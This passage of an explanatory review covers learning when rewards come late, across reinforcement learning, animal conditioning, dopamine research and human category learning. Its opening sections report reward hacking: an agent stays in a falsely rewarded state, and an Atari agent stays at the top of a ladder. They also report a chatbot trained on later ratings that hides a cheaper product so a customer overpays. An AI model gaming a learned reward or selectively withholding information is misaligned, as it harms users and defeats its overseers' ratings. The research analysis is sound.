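Marklund and colleagues show how much damage this can do in an example with three states. The common state gives a reward of 0, the means gives −1, and the end gives a large reward, M. At each step the agent can try to move or stay where it is. From the common state, an attempt to move reaches the means with a small probability, ε. From the means, moving always reaches the end, and from the end the agent always returns to the common state.

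With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always moves spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, one at the means and one at the end. It earns 99 every 102 steps, or 0.97 a step, the best possible result. The worst possible result is −1 a step, from going to the means and staying there.

Now suppose that the learned reward is correct except at the means, where it is M/20, or 5, instead of −1.

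| Behaviour | Learned reward per step | True reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Always move | 1.03 | 0.97 |
| Stay at the means | 5 | −1 |

An agent that maximises the learned reward stays at the means forever and gets the lowest possible true reward. Even a reward of 1 at the means would be enough to cause this, although the reward at the end is 100 times as large.

Marklund and colleagues express the size of the error as a degree of conflation, β:

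learned reward = (1 − β) × true reward + β × value

Their formulas imply that the agent in this example gets stuck once β exceeds about 0.02. The threshold is this low because the agent has to wait a long time for another chance to achieve the end, and it can collect the reward for the means at every step while it waits. If ε were 0.5, the average stay in the common state would be 2 steps instead of 100, and β would have to exceed about 0.58 for the agent to get stuck.

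Their main theorem covers only this example, and they expect learned rewards in practice to be messier than a simple mixture of reward and value. They cite a real case that resembles the example, an earlier experiment by Ibarz and colleagues in which an agent learned the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from a reward model trained on human preferences. The agent had to use a ladder on its way to a key. The learned reward rose as the agent climbed, and the agent stayed at the top indefinitely.

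### Horizon and the timing of approval

The three-state agent fails because it adds up the forecasts from every step as if each were a separate reward. An agent that looked only one step ahead would behave perfectly even if its reward were pure value. It would move from the means to the end because the end's value is 1.97 higher, and in the common state it would try to move because the means has a higher value.

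MONA, the method of Farquhar and colleagues, makes use of this by combining an overseer's forecast with a horizon of one step. Ordinary chatbot training is also less prone to this problem when it gives one reward for a finished answer, since the model cannot repeatedly earn reward for partial progress. The risk is greater for agents that receive a learned reward at many steps of a long task.

Another remedy is to change what the rating measures. Knox and colleagues studied rewards based on an action's advantage, meaning how much worse it is than the best action available. In the three-state example, staying at the means would then give a reward of −1.97 per step and moving would give 0, so the agent would move. Exact advantages leave the best policy unchanged, but Knox and colleagues found that agents did poorly with learned approximations. Marklund and Van Roy proposed instead using the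 same choices to learn reward and value separately. This method needs more varied comparisons than one-step clips from a shared start, which would reveal little about the reward because it cancels out.

MONA and hindsight ratings seem to conflict on when people should rate an agent's actions, because they address different failures. In MONA, people give approval before the consequences, which guards against rigged results but not against persuasion. Hindsight ratings come after the consequences, which removes much of the benefit of a false forecast but gives the agent a reason to influence what the rater later finds out.

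One of Liang and colleagues' chatbots shows how this can happen. A simulated customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had adjustable racks, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot trained on later ratings mentioned only the more expensive one, and the customer bought it. The true utility was 0.81 instead of 1. In training, the rater had learned only about the product the customer chose, so a suitable but overpriced dishwasher would have looked like a success to the rater. Liang and colleagues also trained chatbots with raters who saw full information about every option, and those raters would have known about the cheaper dishwasher.

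## Conditioning experiments: cues that compete across a delay

To find out which of two signals an animal or person relies on, psychologists train the learner with both signals together, then present one alone and measure the response. Presenting one alone breaks the correlation between the signals, as switching on the light above an empty tank does in the workshop.

Psychologists call this training conditioning. In Pavlovian conditioning, the animal gets an outcome such as food or a mild shock after a cue such as a tone, whatever it does. In instrumental conditioning, the animal has to act to get the outcome, for example by pecking a key. Both usually work less well when there is a delay between the cue or action and the outcome.

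Closeness in time is not enough for learning, however. If shocks come as often without a tone as with it, animals do not learn to fear the tone, even though some shocks follow it immediately. Learning about a cue also depends on the other cues presented with it. In overshadowing, which Pavlov described, a learner responds less to a cue if it was trained together with another cue than if it was trained alone. In blocking, which Leon Kamin demonstrated in the 1960s, an animal that has already learned that one cue predicts the outcome learns little about a new cue presented alongside it.

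Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner explained both effects in 1972 with a single rule. After each trial, the strength of every cue that was present changes by

change = α × (outcome − total strength of all cues present)

where α is the learning rate. Like the valve and the light at step 9 of the workshop, two equally noticeable cues that start at zero each stop at 0.5, whereas a cue trained alone reaches 1, which is overshadowing. If one cue is already at 1, no error remains and a new cue stays at 0, which is blocking. The rule treats each trial as a single moment, so it makes no prediction about a delay within the trial.

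### A rival inside the gap

*Information effects on the response-reinforcer association* (Williams, 1978) describes an experiment in which pigeons earned food, delivered after a delay, by pecking a key that lit up from time to time. In some conditions, a second lit key or a tone, each already paired with food, came on during the delay as a competing cue. The pigeons pecked the first key less in these conditions than when the delay was empty. Williams had found a similar effect in 1975 when the delay contained a response already paired with food.

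The signal seems to have weakened what the birds learned about the link between pecking and food. They probably did not peck the first key less just because they were busy pecking the second, since the tone did not make them peck and reduced pecking at the first key just as much. General distraction also seems unlikely, because the signal had no such effect when Williams delivered food whether or not the pigeon pecked.

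Williams concluded that this link depends on information in the same way as the link between a cue and food. The delay between the peck and the food was the same with or without the signal, so a rule that assigns credit only by closeness in time would have credited the peck equally in both conditions. But when the signal was present, something else already predicted the food. By the same logic, a workshop agent that had learned elsewhere that the light means reward would learn less about the valve. If only a peck could produce the signal, tabular one-step TD learning would give nearly the opposite result, because the signal's value would pass back to the peck.

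The effect may not be reliable. Other researchers had reported that a signal for food during the delay could prevent animals from learning a new response at all. Fox and Reilly (2014), in *On the Reliability of Blocking Effects in Response Acquisition with Delayed Reinforcement*, tried to reproduce this in two experiments, training the animals on the signal beforehand in one of them. The animals learned the response in both. This does not directly contradict Williams, because a signal could weaken a response without preventing it. In one experiment, responding again during the delay did not restart the delay, so food may have followed some responses much sooner than planned, which would have made learning easier.

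### Shooting at mushrooms

A signal in the gap can also help. In *Temporal contiguity determines overshadowing and potentiation of human Action-Outcome performance*, Alcalá, Kirkden and colleagues (2022) asked 81 people to play a game in which pressing the space bar shot at invading mushrooms. In some rounds every press caused an explosion, and in others about two in three did. The explosion came 2 or 6 seconds after the press. In half the rounds, the sky turned grey for half a second, starting 1.5 seconds after each successful press. After each two-minute round, the players rated from 0 to 100 how far their presses had caused the explosions.

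Another 81 people played with a delay of 6 seconds throughout, and the grey flash came either immediately after the press or just before the explosion.

| Experiment | Delay | Grey flash | Presses per round | Causal rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 s | None | 36.7 | 65.6 |
| 1 | 2 s | 1.5 s after the press | 33.0 | 65.3 |
| 1 | 6 s | None | 29.5 | 44.9 |
| 1 | 6 s | 1.5 s after the press | 32.2 | 56.6 |
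| 2 | 6 s | None | 31.1 | 31.0 |
| 2 | 6 s | Immediately after the press | 37.1 | 48.1 |
| 2 | 6 s | Just before the explosion | 29.6 | 36.7 |

With a 2-second delay, the flash reduced pressing by about a tenth but left the ratings unchanged. With a 6-second delay, the same flash increased both pressing and ratings. A flash just before the explosion, after a long wait, had no significant effect on either measure, although it is the closest match to the workshop's light. If delay always favoured whatever comes just before the reward, this flash should have competed most strongly with the press.

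In a third experiment, with a 2-second delay, the flash was either grey or bright white. People pressed 39.8 times without a flash, 37.4 times with the grey one and 34.2 times with the white one. The more noticeable signal competed more strongly, much as a stronger shortcut did in Hermann and colleagues' networks.

The flash may have helped because of the game's instructions, which told players that a flash could mean their own weapon, or a comrade's, was firing. A flash immediately after a press was therefore evidence that the press had worked. The experiments also didn't test how much people relied on the flash, since they measured only how much people pressed and what they believed about pressing. A test would have needed to present the flash without a press and see whether people expected an explosion.

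### Rivals that both come before the gap

In the workshop, the delay separates the valve from the reward but leaves the light right next to the reward. If the light were instead a lamp on the valve handle that lit up as the handle turned, the lamp and the valve would be equally far from the reward in time. There would then be no obvious reason for a longer delay to favour either one.

Urcelay and Miller tested competing cues in rats by playing a loud tone and a soft clicker together before a mild shock. The tone overshadowed the clicker when the shock followed immediately, but not when it came 10 seconds later. With a 20-second gap, the tone strengthened the response to the clicker, an effect known as potentiation.

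Herrera, Alcalá and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal and Spatial Contiguity Are Necessary for Competition Between Events*, looked for the same pattern in people with a version of the video game *Space Invaders*. Occasionally, a mothership froze the player's ship and took away 300 points unless the player was already sheltering in a corner. Coloured lights warned that it was coming. One warning, A, was a single light. The other combined a light of another colour, X, with three lights of a third colour, B. After training, the researchers presented X and A separately and measured how much time people spent in the shelter.

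In the first three experiments, 14 people each saw every signal 16 times, with a gap of 0, 3 or 9 seconds before the mothership. With no gap, people sheltered less in response to X than to A, so B had overshadowed X. With a gap of 3 or 9 seconds, the difference was not significant. Herrera and colleagues then varied the number of training trials, the length of the signals, the time between trials and the regularity of the gap. They found overshadowing in every group without a gap and in no group with one.

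They also tested distance in space by having 78 people search a virtual kite-shaped arena for a hidden Wi-Fi hotspot. A coloured stretch of wall close to the hotspot weakened what people learned from the arena's shape, but one further away did not. Across all the experiments, the average overshadowing effect was 0.80 standard deviations when the cues were close to the outcome in time or space, and 0.07 when they were not. In the experiments on time alone, the results with a gap were 6.8 times as probable if there was no overshadowing as if there was some.

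Alcalá, Ogallar and colleagues (2023), in *Further evidence for the role of temporal contiguity*, used sounds instead of lights in the same game and found that a 5-second gap still reduced overshadowing. Alcalá, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *Contiguity and overshadowing interactions in the rapid-streaming procedure*, used a faster task. They showed people quick sequences of shapes and pictures, with gaps of up to one second, and asked how closely each shape was related to a picture. In most of the experiments, a rival shape and a gap each lowered the ratings, but the gap did not reduce the effect of the rival. Researchers have failed to find competition between cues in some category-learning tasks.

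The evidence from the *Space Invaders* game has weaknesses. In the three experiments that trained groups both with and without a gap, overshadowing did not differ significantly between the groups. Herrera and colleagues relied instead on preplanned separate tests of each group and on the pooled results.

The other concerns whether people had learned which signals mattered. In most of the groups with a gap, people sheltered no more during the warnings than during harmless signals, which the mothership never followed. They did shelter more in the gap after a warning, but the researchers didn't record the same period after harmless signals. People may have sheltered a few seconds after any signal, in which case equal responses to A and X are weak evidence about competition.

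### Why standard models do not predict it

A simple way to add a gap to the Rescorla-Wagner rule is to assume that the memory of both cues fades before the outcome arrives, which lowers α for both. The table gives the strengths if the gap reduces α from 0.2 to 0.02.

| Training | Cue trained alone | Cue trained with a rival | Loss due to the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gap, 16 trials | 0.97 | 0.50 | 49% |
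| Gap, 16 trials | 0.28 | 0.24 | 13% |
| Gap, 200 trials | 0.98 | 0.50 | 49% |

The gap postpones most of the competition between the cues, so little of it is visible after 16 trials. Early in training, the two cues together predict little of the outcome, and the remaining error is large enough for both to gain strength. They begin to limit each other only as their total prediction approaches 1.

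Herrera and colleagues argue that fading memory cannot explain their results because some of their experiments included enough training for competition to appear. This is uncertain because participants discriminated poorly between warnings and harmless signals. An experimenter could settle this by training people with a gap until they responded to A as strongly as people trained without one, before testing X. If there was still no overshadowing, the delay would have changed which cues people relied on, and not merely slowed their learning.

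As an alternative, Herrera and colleagues modified a theory by the psychologist John Pearce, in which a learner treats two cues that appear together as a single pattern. The response to one cue alone then depends on how similar it is to the whole pattern:

response to X = strength of the pattern BX × similarity of X to BX

similarity = (c / x) × (c / b)

Here c is the share of a cue's elements common to both cues, x is the share unique to X, and b is the share unique to B. If c is 0.3 and x and b are 0.7, the similarity is 0.18, so the response to X alone is weak. Herrera and colleagues propose that people forget unique details during a gap, which would reduce x and b. If all three shares are 0.5, the similarity is 1 and overshadowing disappears. If c is 0.7 and x and b are 0.3, the similarity is 5.4, which would produce potentiation.

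The theory covers all three results with a single change, but Herrera and colleagues chose these shares to illustrate the results and did not measure them. A similarity of 5.4 would also mean that X alone evoked more than five times the response to the complete pattern, which is hard to interpret.

Alcalá, Lee and Urcelay (2026), in *When time matters*, tested the assumption that a gap makes people generalise more widely. In two online experiments with 252 and 250 people, lightning usually followed an aqua rectangle but never a slightly greener or bluer one. The lightning came 8 seconds after the rectangle disappeared for some people and immediately for others, who had seen the rectangle for either 4 or 12 seconds. When then shown colours from green to blue, people trained with the gap expected lightning after a wider range of them, especially on the green side. How long the rectangle was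 visible made no significant difference. This supports one part of the explanation, though these experiments had no rival cue.

If the explanation is right, the lack of competition would not keep a learner from relying on proxies. A person who no longer distinguishes the two cues in a pair would respond to either one, even a proxy that appears alone.

TD learning can explain some of the results from experiments in which a competing cue occurs during the delay. Alcalá, Kirkden and colleagues point out that, in TD models, a late event competes less with an early one when the interval between them is longer. This fits their finding of competition at 2 seconds but not at 6, but it is less clear how such models would produce the increase in pressing.

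### Searching forwards or backwards

Researchers can also learn how animals assign credit by studying the dopamine system. When an animal learns, the responses of its dopamine neurons closely resemble the TD error, which many neuroscientists take as evidence that the brain uses a form of TD learning.

In 2022, Jeong and colleagues proposed an alternative called ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations). A TD learner estimates what reward to expect after a cue, whereas an ANCCR learner starts from a reward and looks back for events that came before it unusually often. The results can differ greatly. If half of all tones lead to a reward and a tone precedes every reward, the probability of a reward after a tone is 0.5, but the probability that a tone came before a reward is 1.

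Looking back requires a memory of earlier events. In *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, Floeder, Jeong and colleagues explain that a learner who forgets too quickly will miss early causes, while one who remembers too long will find false ones. In their model, this memory is shorter when events are more frequent.

This would affect the competition between early causes and late proxies. Suppose a cause occurs 20 seconds before a reward and a proxy 1 second before it, and the memory of each fades exponentially. With a time constant of 10 seconds, the memory of the cause is 15 per cent as strong as that of the proxy when the reward arrives. With a time constant of 100 seconds, it is 83 per cent as strong. Frequent rewards would therefore favour the proxy more than rare ones would.

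Floeder and colleagues tested a different prediction of the model. They played mice an 8-second tone and gave them sugar water a second after it ended. Dopamine rose steadily before the reward only when the pitch of the tone changed as the reward approached and the trials were close together, with an average of 8 seconds between them instead of 55. The model predicted this, but the result does not show which events the mice would credit if a cause and a proxy competed.

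### Free rewards and signalled rewards

Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, reported results that conflict with ANCCR. They trained 30 mice with an odour, A, that was followed by a drop of water 75 per cent of the time, and the mice learned to lick in anticipation. They then gave one group extra drops without warning, in trials that had previously been blank. Another group received the same extra drops, but after a new odour, C.

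Contingency is commonly defined as the probability of a reward after a cue minus the probability without it. The extra drops reduced odour A's contingency from 0.75 to 0.25 in both groups. A simple backward-looking measure was also the same in both groups, at 0.5. But only the mice that received unsignalled drops licked less after odour A, and their dopamine response to it fell more than the other group's did. Fullness cannot explain the difference, since both groups received the same amount of water.

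TD learning can explain the difference if the response to odour A is the TD error when the odour appears. Unexpected drops of water make the time between trials more valuable, so the arrival of odour A is a smaller improvement, even though the odour predicts water as reliably as before.

Whether the explanation works depends on how the model represents the time between trials. A TD model that ignored this time predicted no change in either group. A model that gave each moment since the last trial its own state, as if the mice had a perfect clock, predicted a fall in both. This freedom to choose the states makes TD learning easier to fit to the data. In its favour, Qian and colleagues found that recurrent networks trained by TD learning developed states similar to those of their best hand-built model without anyone specifying them.

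Unrelated rewards that arrive during a long wait dilute the credit a cause receives. The results with odour C suggest that animals avoid some of this dilution when those rewards have their own signals, although the experiment did not vary a delay.

### Fewer rewards, more learning from each

Results from the same laboratory as ANCCR pose a problem for standard TD models. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke and colleagues (2026) varied the time between rewards. According to Dolan (2026), in *Neuroscientists just upended our understanding of Pavlovian learning*, they used 101 mice and played a short tone before giving thirsty mice sugar water. Some mice received this pairing every 60 seconds and others every 600 seconds.

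The mice with the longer interval needed about a tenth as many pairings to learn. Both groups therefore learned in about the same total time, although the mice with the shorter interval received ten times as many rewards. Dopamine responses to the tone followed the same pattern and appeared a few trials before the mice began to lick in anticipation.

The researchers checked that the result was not simply due to fewer rewards per day or more time in the chamber. They found the same pattern with mild shocks. In another test, the tone still came every 60 seconds, but the reward followed it only 10 to 50 per cent of the time. The dopamine response developed after far fewer rewards than in mice rewarded every time, which suggests that the time between rewards matters more than the time between tones. The rule did not hold when rewards were an hour apart.

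ANCCR reproduced this proportional increase in simulations, but the traditional models did not. However, TD learning does not require a fixed step size, and a version whose step size grew with the time between rewards might also fit these results while still explaining the difference between free and signalled rewards that Qian and colleagues found.

Burke and colleagues varied the time between rewards, not the delay between a cue and its reward. If a mouse learns ten times as much from each reward about every preceding event, it learns faster per reward but divides the credit among those events as before. Spacing rewards further apart would change which event gets the most credit only if it also made the mouse remember early events for longer, as Floeder and colleagues propose. To test this, an experimenter could train mice with an early cue and a late one, at both 60 and 600 seconds between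 rewards, and then present each cue alone.

### Differences from gradient descent

Of these effects, blocking is the most likely to also occur in artificial networks, because gradient descent on a prediction error also stops changing the weights once the error is zero. If a network already predicts the reward perfectly from the light, more training on the same data won't teach it about the valve, however long the training lasts.

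There is less reason to expect a delay to end the competition between simultaneous cues. A Transformer with both cues still in its input window can access their details, so a delay does not make them more alike. In a simple linear network with a perfect memory, the cues would compete fully after enough training, as in the last row of the table above. A recurrent network with a small memory might lose the details that distinguish two cues during a long delay, but none of these experiments tested one.

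The rule that Burke and colleagues found has no counterpart in ordinary network training. A designer or an optimiser sets the size of each update, usually regardless of how much simulated time has passed since the last reward. Ten times as many rewards usually means ten times as many useful examples. Dolan suggests that borrowing the rule could help AI systems learn from less data. But larger updates would also magnify the noise in each reward. If the rule multiplied the updates for the valve and the light by the same factor, the network would learn about both sooner but rely on the light just as much.

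## How people learn from early and late feedback

People tend to learn more from a result they see immediately than from one they see a few seconds later, even when both count equally.

### Two halves of one reward

In *Delayed reward information is underweighted in reinforcement learning with dispersed feedback* (Cotet, Poensgen and Krajbich, 2026), people repeatedly chose between two options from a set of six coloured rectangles or patterned discs. Each choice earned points in two parts, one shown immediately and the other after the next choice. The screen showed the earlier choice again with its late points, so nobody had to guess which choice had earned them. Both parts were accurate and counted equally towards a payment at the end of the session.

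Suppose option A gives 9 points immediately and 5 later, while option B gives 6 immediately and 10 later. Option B is worth 2 points more in total. But a person who counts early points 2.4 times as heavily as late ones would value A at 26.6 and B at 24.4, and so choose the worse option.

| | Colours (87 people) | Patterns (90 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on early points, relative to late points | 2.4 | 1.4 |
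| Correct choices when the better option paid more early | 88% | 77% |
| Correct choices when the better option paid more late | 53% | 62% |

The weights measure reliance because they come from a regression that estimates how much a difference in early points changes people's choices when late points are equal. In the colour study, people did hardly better than chance when the better option gave more points late.

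A preference for seeing good news sooner is an unlikely explanation. In the colour study, people lost an average of €1.73 on trials where the better option paid late and €0.64 on trials where it paid early. If this preference explained the difference, people would have been willing to give up about €1.09 to see high numbers a few seconds earlier. They also remembered late points less accurately. In a later study, people's estimates of the average points were off by 2.0 for the early part and 2.7 for the late part.

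Cotet and colleagues also tested whether people paid less attention to late points, or cared less about them because they felt less responsible for them. Eye tracking showed that people spent 52 to 54 per cent of their viewing time on the early points, and those who looked at them more did not consistently have a larger bias. Another 57 people watched someone else make 63 choices before making their own. They still gave early points about 1.8 times as much weight as late ones.

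### Slow learning or lasting neglect?

Cotet and colleagues attribute most of the bias to slower learning from late feedback. Their model keeps a separate estimate for each part of an option's points. In the colour study, the average learning rate was 0.27 for early points and 0.14 for late ones.

A slower learning rate alone would produce a bias that eventually fades. After five updates, an estimate that starts at zero reaches 79 per cent of the true value with a rate of 0.27 and 53 per cent with a rate of 0.14. After 17 updates, about the number of times people chose the average option in the whole experiment, it reaches 92 per cent with the slower rate and over 99 per cent with the faster one.

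Instead, the bias grew with practice. The weights on both parts increased, as they would if people made fewer random choices. But the early weight grew 3.2 times as fast as the late one in the colour study and 1.8 times as fast in the pattern study. Both figures are higher than the overall ratios of 2.4 and 1.4, so the imbalance itself probably widened. Simulations with the two learning rates did not reproduce this growth.

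Another model assumes that people learn equally fast from both parts but discount the late part when they choose. It best fit 31 per cent of the 263 people across the four studies, compared with 13 per cent for the model with only unequal learning rates. That comparison is weak evidence, because when Cotet and colleagues simulated people who only learned more slowly from the late part, the comparison wrongly classified 47 per cent of them as discounting it. The growth of the bias is better evidence that timing changed what people relied on and didn't just slow their learning.

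The late points always arrived after another choice, at the same time as that choice's early points, so the study cannot separate the effect of waiting from the effect of what happened during the wait.

### Combining features when feedback is late

Cotet and colleagues told people what to add up, but in category-learning experiments people have to discover which features matter. In a typical experiment, people see striped discs that vary in the width and tilt of their stripes, and learn by trial and error which discs belong to category A and which to B. In a rule-based task, a single feature determines the category, so discs with wide stripes might belong to A. In an information-integration task, the category depends on width and tilt together, in a way that is hard to put into words.

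Maddox, Ashby and Bohil (2003), in *Delayed feedback effects on rule-based and information-integration category learning*, compared feedback given half a second after each answer with feedback given 2.5, 5 or 10 seconds after it. The delay did not affect accuracy in the rule-based task but lowered it in the information-integration task. Maddox and colleagues fitted models to people's answers and found that the drop came from greater use of simple rules. With late feedback, more people seemed to judge the discs by one feature when they needed both.

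*Supervisory control of declarative and procedural responding* (Ashby, 2026) describes an information-integration task in which the best rule based on one feature is right 82 per cent of the time, while combining the features gives the right answer 99.7 per cent of the time. The simple rule resembles a shortcut, because it works on most examples and fails where the neglected feature matters. But the width of the stripes is part of what determines the category, whereas the light in the workshop is only a proxy.

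Maddox and colleagues explain the difference by proposing two learning systems. One tests rules that people can state and holds them in working memory, where they survive a wait of several seconds. The other gradually links what a person sees to a response. *A computational model of the temporal dynamics of plasticity in procedural learning* (Valentin, Maddox and Ashby, 2014) models this second system in the striatum, a region deep in the brain. In the model, seeing a disc starts a chemical process at the active connections, which peaks and then fades. Positive feedback releases dopamine, which strengthens a connection only while that process is still active there, much as an eligibility trace determines which states get credit.

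The model reproduces a pattern seen in people, who learned information-integration tasks best when feedback came after half a second, slightly less well when it came immediately or after one second, and hardly at all when it came after 2.5 seconds. However, Valentin and colleagues chose the lag of the chemical process to produce the optimum at half a second, so that optimum is not an independent prediction.

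If this account is right, late feedback keeps people using the simple rules they started with. Ashby argues that nearly everyone begins with such rules and gives them up only if the other system is performing well in the background. Late feedback stops that system from learning, so people have no better strategy to switch to.

An earlier experiment by Crossley and Ashby supports the idea of background learning. People sorted discs by one feature at a time for 600 trials, then moved to a task that required both features. They did as well as people who had practised the combined task from the start. But when feedback in the first 600 trials came 2.5 seconds late, the practice did not help them with the combined task. Late feedback can therefore reduce what people learn about a combination of features, even while they are using a rule that does not require the combination.

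### One learning system or two?

A delay can reduce accuracy more in one task than in another even if people learn both in the same way. Suppose accuracy depends only on how much a person has learned, and accuracy in the easier task is near its maximum. A delay that slightly reduces learning might then lower accuracy from 97 to 96 per cent in the easier task and from 85 to 70 per cent in the harder one.

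Dunn, Newell and Kalish (2012) tested for this in *The Effect of Feedback Delay and Feedback Type on Perceptual Category Learning* by plotting accuracy in one task against accuracy in the other at different delays and stages of practice. If a single quantity determines both, the points should lie on one rising curve. In their first experiment, people waited half a second or 5 seconds for feedback while looking at a striped patch that changed from trial to trial. The points did not fit one curve, which suggests that more than one process was involved.

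Dunn and colleagues then replaced the changing patch with a fixed cross-hatched pattern, and the selective effect of delay disappeared. The wait was just as long, so time alone cannot explain the original loss. A new striped patch may interfere with a person's memory of the disc. Valentin and colleagues put the remaining loss at about 10 percentage points, compared with 20 for the striped patch, and suggest instead that some people pictured the disc during the wait and memorised its category.

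In *Deferred feedback sharply dissociates implicit and explicit category learning*, Smith, Boomer and colleagues (2014) deferred feedback until people had answered six questions, then played a high tone for each correct answer and, after those, a low tone for each wrong one. They found that this eliminated information-integration learning and left people using unsuitable rules. But grouping the tones also concealed which answers were right, so the procedure removed information as well as delaying it.

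In *The effect of deferring feedback on rule-based and information-integration category learning*, Edmunds, Carpenter and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment and varied the task and the pictures. Some people saw rectangles of dots that varied in size and density, and others saw lines that varied in length and tilt. The researchers also added a task with a two-part rule, such as putting short, upright lines in category A and everything else in category B. The table gives accuracy over the last 100 of 600 trials.

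| Pictures | What determines the category | Immediate feedback | Deferred feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dots | Size alone | 85% | 84% |
| Dots | Size and density combined | 82% | 71% |
| Dots | Two-part rule | 75% | 72% |
| Lines | Two-part rule | 82% | 74% |

The figures leave out people who failed to learn, most of whom had received deferred feedback. With lines, deferring feedback harmed learning of the two-part rule as much as it harmed information-integration learning. With dots, it harmed learning of the two-part rule much less. If people learn rules through a separate system, deferral should not have harmed learning of the rule for lines. If deferral harms learning of any task that uses two features, it should also have harmed learning of the rule for dots. Edmunds and colleagues conclude that neither theory easily explains both results.

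The claim that delay changes which features people use depends on fitting models to each person's answers to infer a strategy. Edmunds and colleagues decided against this method because earlier work had shown that it often identifies the wrong strategy. An experimenter could test more directly which features people rely on by training them with early or late feedback, then showing them discs that differ only in tilt. Anyone who judged by width alone would give every disc the same answer.

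Delayed feedback can also impair rule-based learning. Ell, Ing and Maddox (2009), in *Criterial Noise Effects on Rule-Based Category Learning*, found this when people had to learn several cut-off values on one feature. Crossley, Pelzer and Ashby (2026), in *Is There a Criterion in Criterial Learning?*, tested learning a cut-off separately from finding the relevant feature. When they told people which feature mattered, a 3.5-second delay slowed learning of the cut-off. The delay had no significant effect when people had to find the relevant feature among six, each with only two values.

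Neither result is secure, so together they are only weak evidence that delay doesn't affect which features people choose. The effect on cut-offs disappeared when Crossley and colleagues included the people they had excluded as outliers. The study of how people search for the relevant feature had only 34 participants, and the groups differed by 0.47 and 0.68 standard deviations on the two measures, which is large enough to matter if the differences are real.

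### When the outcome loses its value

A person can know that an action is rewarded without knowing what outcome it produces. Psychologists test for this by changing the value of the outcome after training. Someone who acts to get the outcome should respond to the change immediately, while someone acting from habit may carry on as before.

*Delayed rewards weaken human goal directed actions* (Perez and Urcelay, 2025) reports three experiments with 290 people, who played stockbrokers investing in two fictitious companies. In one city they saw the result of a purchase immediately, and in another they saw it 5 seconds later. They then learned that one company's stock had crashed while the other's was doing better, and kept investing without feedback.

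In the city with immediate feedback, people invested more in the successful company than in the failed one. In the city with late feedback, their investments in the two companies did not differ significantly. They also knew less about which key bought shares in which company in the city with late feedback, scoring 0.96 out of 2, compared with 1.24 in the city with immediate feedback.

The effect on investment was small. In the preregistered analysis, the difference between the cities was significant only when Perez and Urcelay combined all three experiments. People had also pressed the keys less often in the city with late feedback, which gave them fewer chances to learn what each key did. The knowledge scores did not predict how strongly a person responded to the crash, though a score from 0 to 2 is a coarse measure.

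Perez and Urcelay suggest that people track how closely the rate of their responses matches the rate of outcomes. A delayed outcome falls in a later stretch of memory than the action that caused it, which weakens the match. On this account, late feedback makes an action less directed at its outcome, but it does not give the person a different goal, such as an investor pressing a key to hear its sound.

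### Judging causes across a gap

Researchers can also ask people how strongly an action causes an outcome. In a common task, people press a button, a triangle sometimes lights up on the screen, and they rate how effective the button is. A delay between the press and the light usually lowers the ratings. *Assessing evidence for a common function of delay in causal learning* (2012) describes an experiment by Shanks and colleagues in which people could not distinguish a button that worked after 4 seconds or more from one that had no effect.

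The psychologist Michael Waldmann proposed that people count a late outcome as two failures, a press without an outcome and an outcome without a press. Suppose a person divides two minutes into 60 intervals of 2 seconds and presses the button in ten of them, well spaced out. Each press lights the triangle 4 seconds later, and nothing else lights it. A person who connects only events in the same interval will see the triangle light in none of the ten intervals with a press and in ten of the 50 without one. The apparent contingency is 0 − 0.2 = −0.2, even though every press lights the triangle.

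A person who expects a 4-second delay can compare each press with the interval two places later. The triangle then lights in all ten of those intervals and in none of the others, so the contingency is 1. This may be why prior knowledge helps. In experiments by Buehner and May, delays had less effect on people's causal judgements when they expected them, and later work by Buehner and McGregor showed that knowing the mechanism also reduced the effect. By the same arithmetic, wrongly expecting a delay could hide an immediate effect.

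Regular delays should also do less harm than irregular ones. If the delay in the example were equally likely to be 2, 4 or 6 seconds, someone who looked 4 seconds after each press would see only a third of the effects, and the contingency would drop to about 0.2. *Stimulus control and delayed outcomes in a human causality judgement task* (Reed, 2023) reports that, as expected, Greville and Buehner found that people gave higher ratings to causes with fixed delays.

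The harm from a delay therefore depends partly on whether the learner knows when to look. In the workshop, someone who knows how long a tank takes to fill would look for the valve's effect twenty steps later and find it every time. But this knowledge would not rule out the light as the cause of the reward, because the light also comes on at a regular time before it. To rule it out, the person would have to know that an indicator light cannot produce the reward, or switch the light on and see whether the reward follows.

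A person's sensitivity to delay in these judgements does not seem to reflect general impatience. *Assessing evidence for a common function of delay in causal learning* also compared people's ratings of delayed causes with their willingness to wait for larger sums of money, and found no relation in either of two experiments. In one study, Cotet and colleagues found a significant link between the learning bias they measured and such choices over only one of three time spans. They found no significant link in another study.

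An event during the gap between a response and its outcome can restore some of the credit lost to the delay. In one of Reed's experiments, people gave higher ratings when a 3-second delay included a signal than when it didn't. Earlier work by Reed found that the benefit depended on how soon the signal followed the response. The mushroom game results fit this finding, since a flash immediately after the press raised ratings more than one just before the explosion. In these cases the extra event increased the credit people gave the cause, whereas the competing cue in overshadowing reduces it.

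Reed also tested how delay affects what people learn about their surroundings. Half of all presses made a triangle appear whether the circle on the screen was black or blue-green, but the triangle came 3 seconds late when the circle was blue-green. People then rated the effect of pressing while they saw circles ranging from green to blue. Their ratings were lowest for the original blue-green and rose as the colours became less like it, so the colour had become a sign that pressing did not work. For another group, the blue-green circle worked the same way, but presses never produced a triangle during training when the circle was black. The pattern reversed in this group, with the highest ratings for the original blue-green. Both groups had the same delay and the same chance of a triangle with the blue-green circle, so what people learned about the colour depended on what they compared it with.

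## Recorded data and deployed systems

An experimenter can set the feedback delay in a laboratory, but in hospital records, brain recordings and commercial products, delays come from the way people work and aren't assigned at random. Such data can show that a signal predicts an outcome, and sometimes that a model depends on the signal, but not, by themselves, that the delay caused the dependence.

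### How suspicion gets ahead of the diagnosis

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. A doctor who suspects it usually orders a blood culture to look for bacteria, and may start antibiotics immediately. The patient often meets the formal criteria only later, and a model trained on the records uses that later time as its label. The doctor's suspicion is a temporal confounder because it influences both an early feature (the blood culture order) and the later label.

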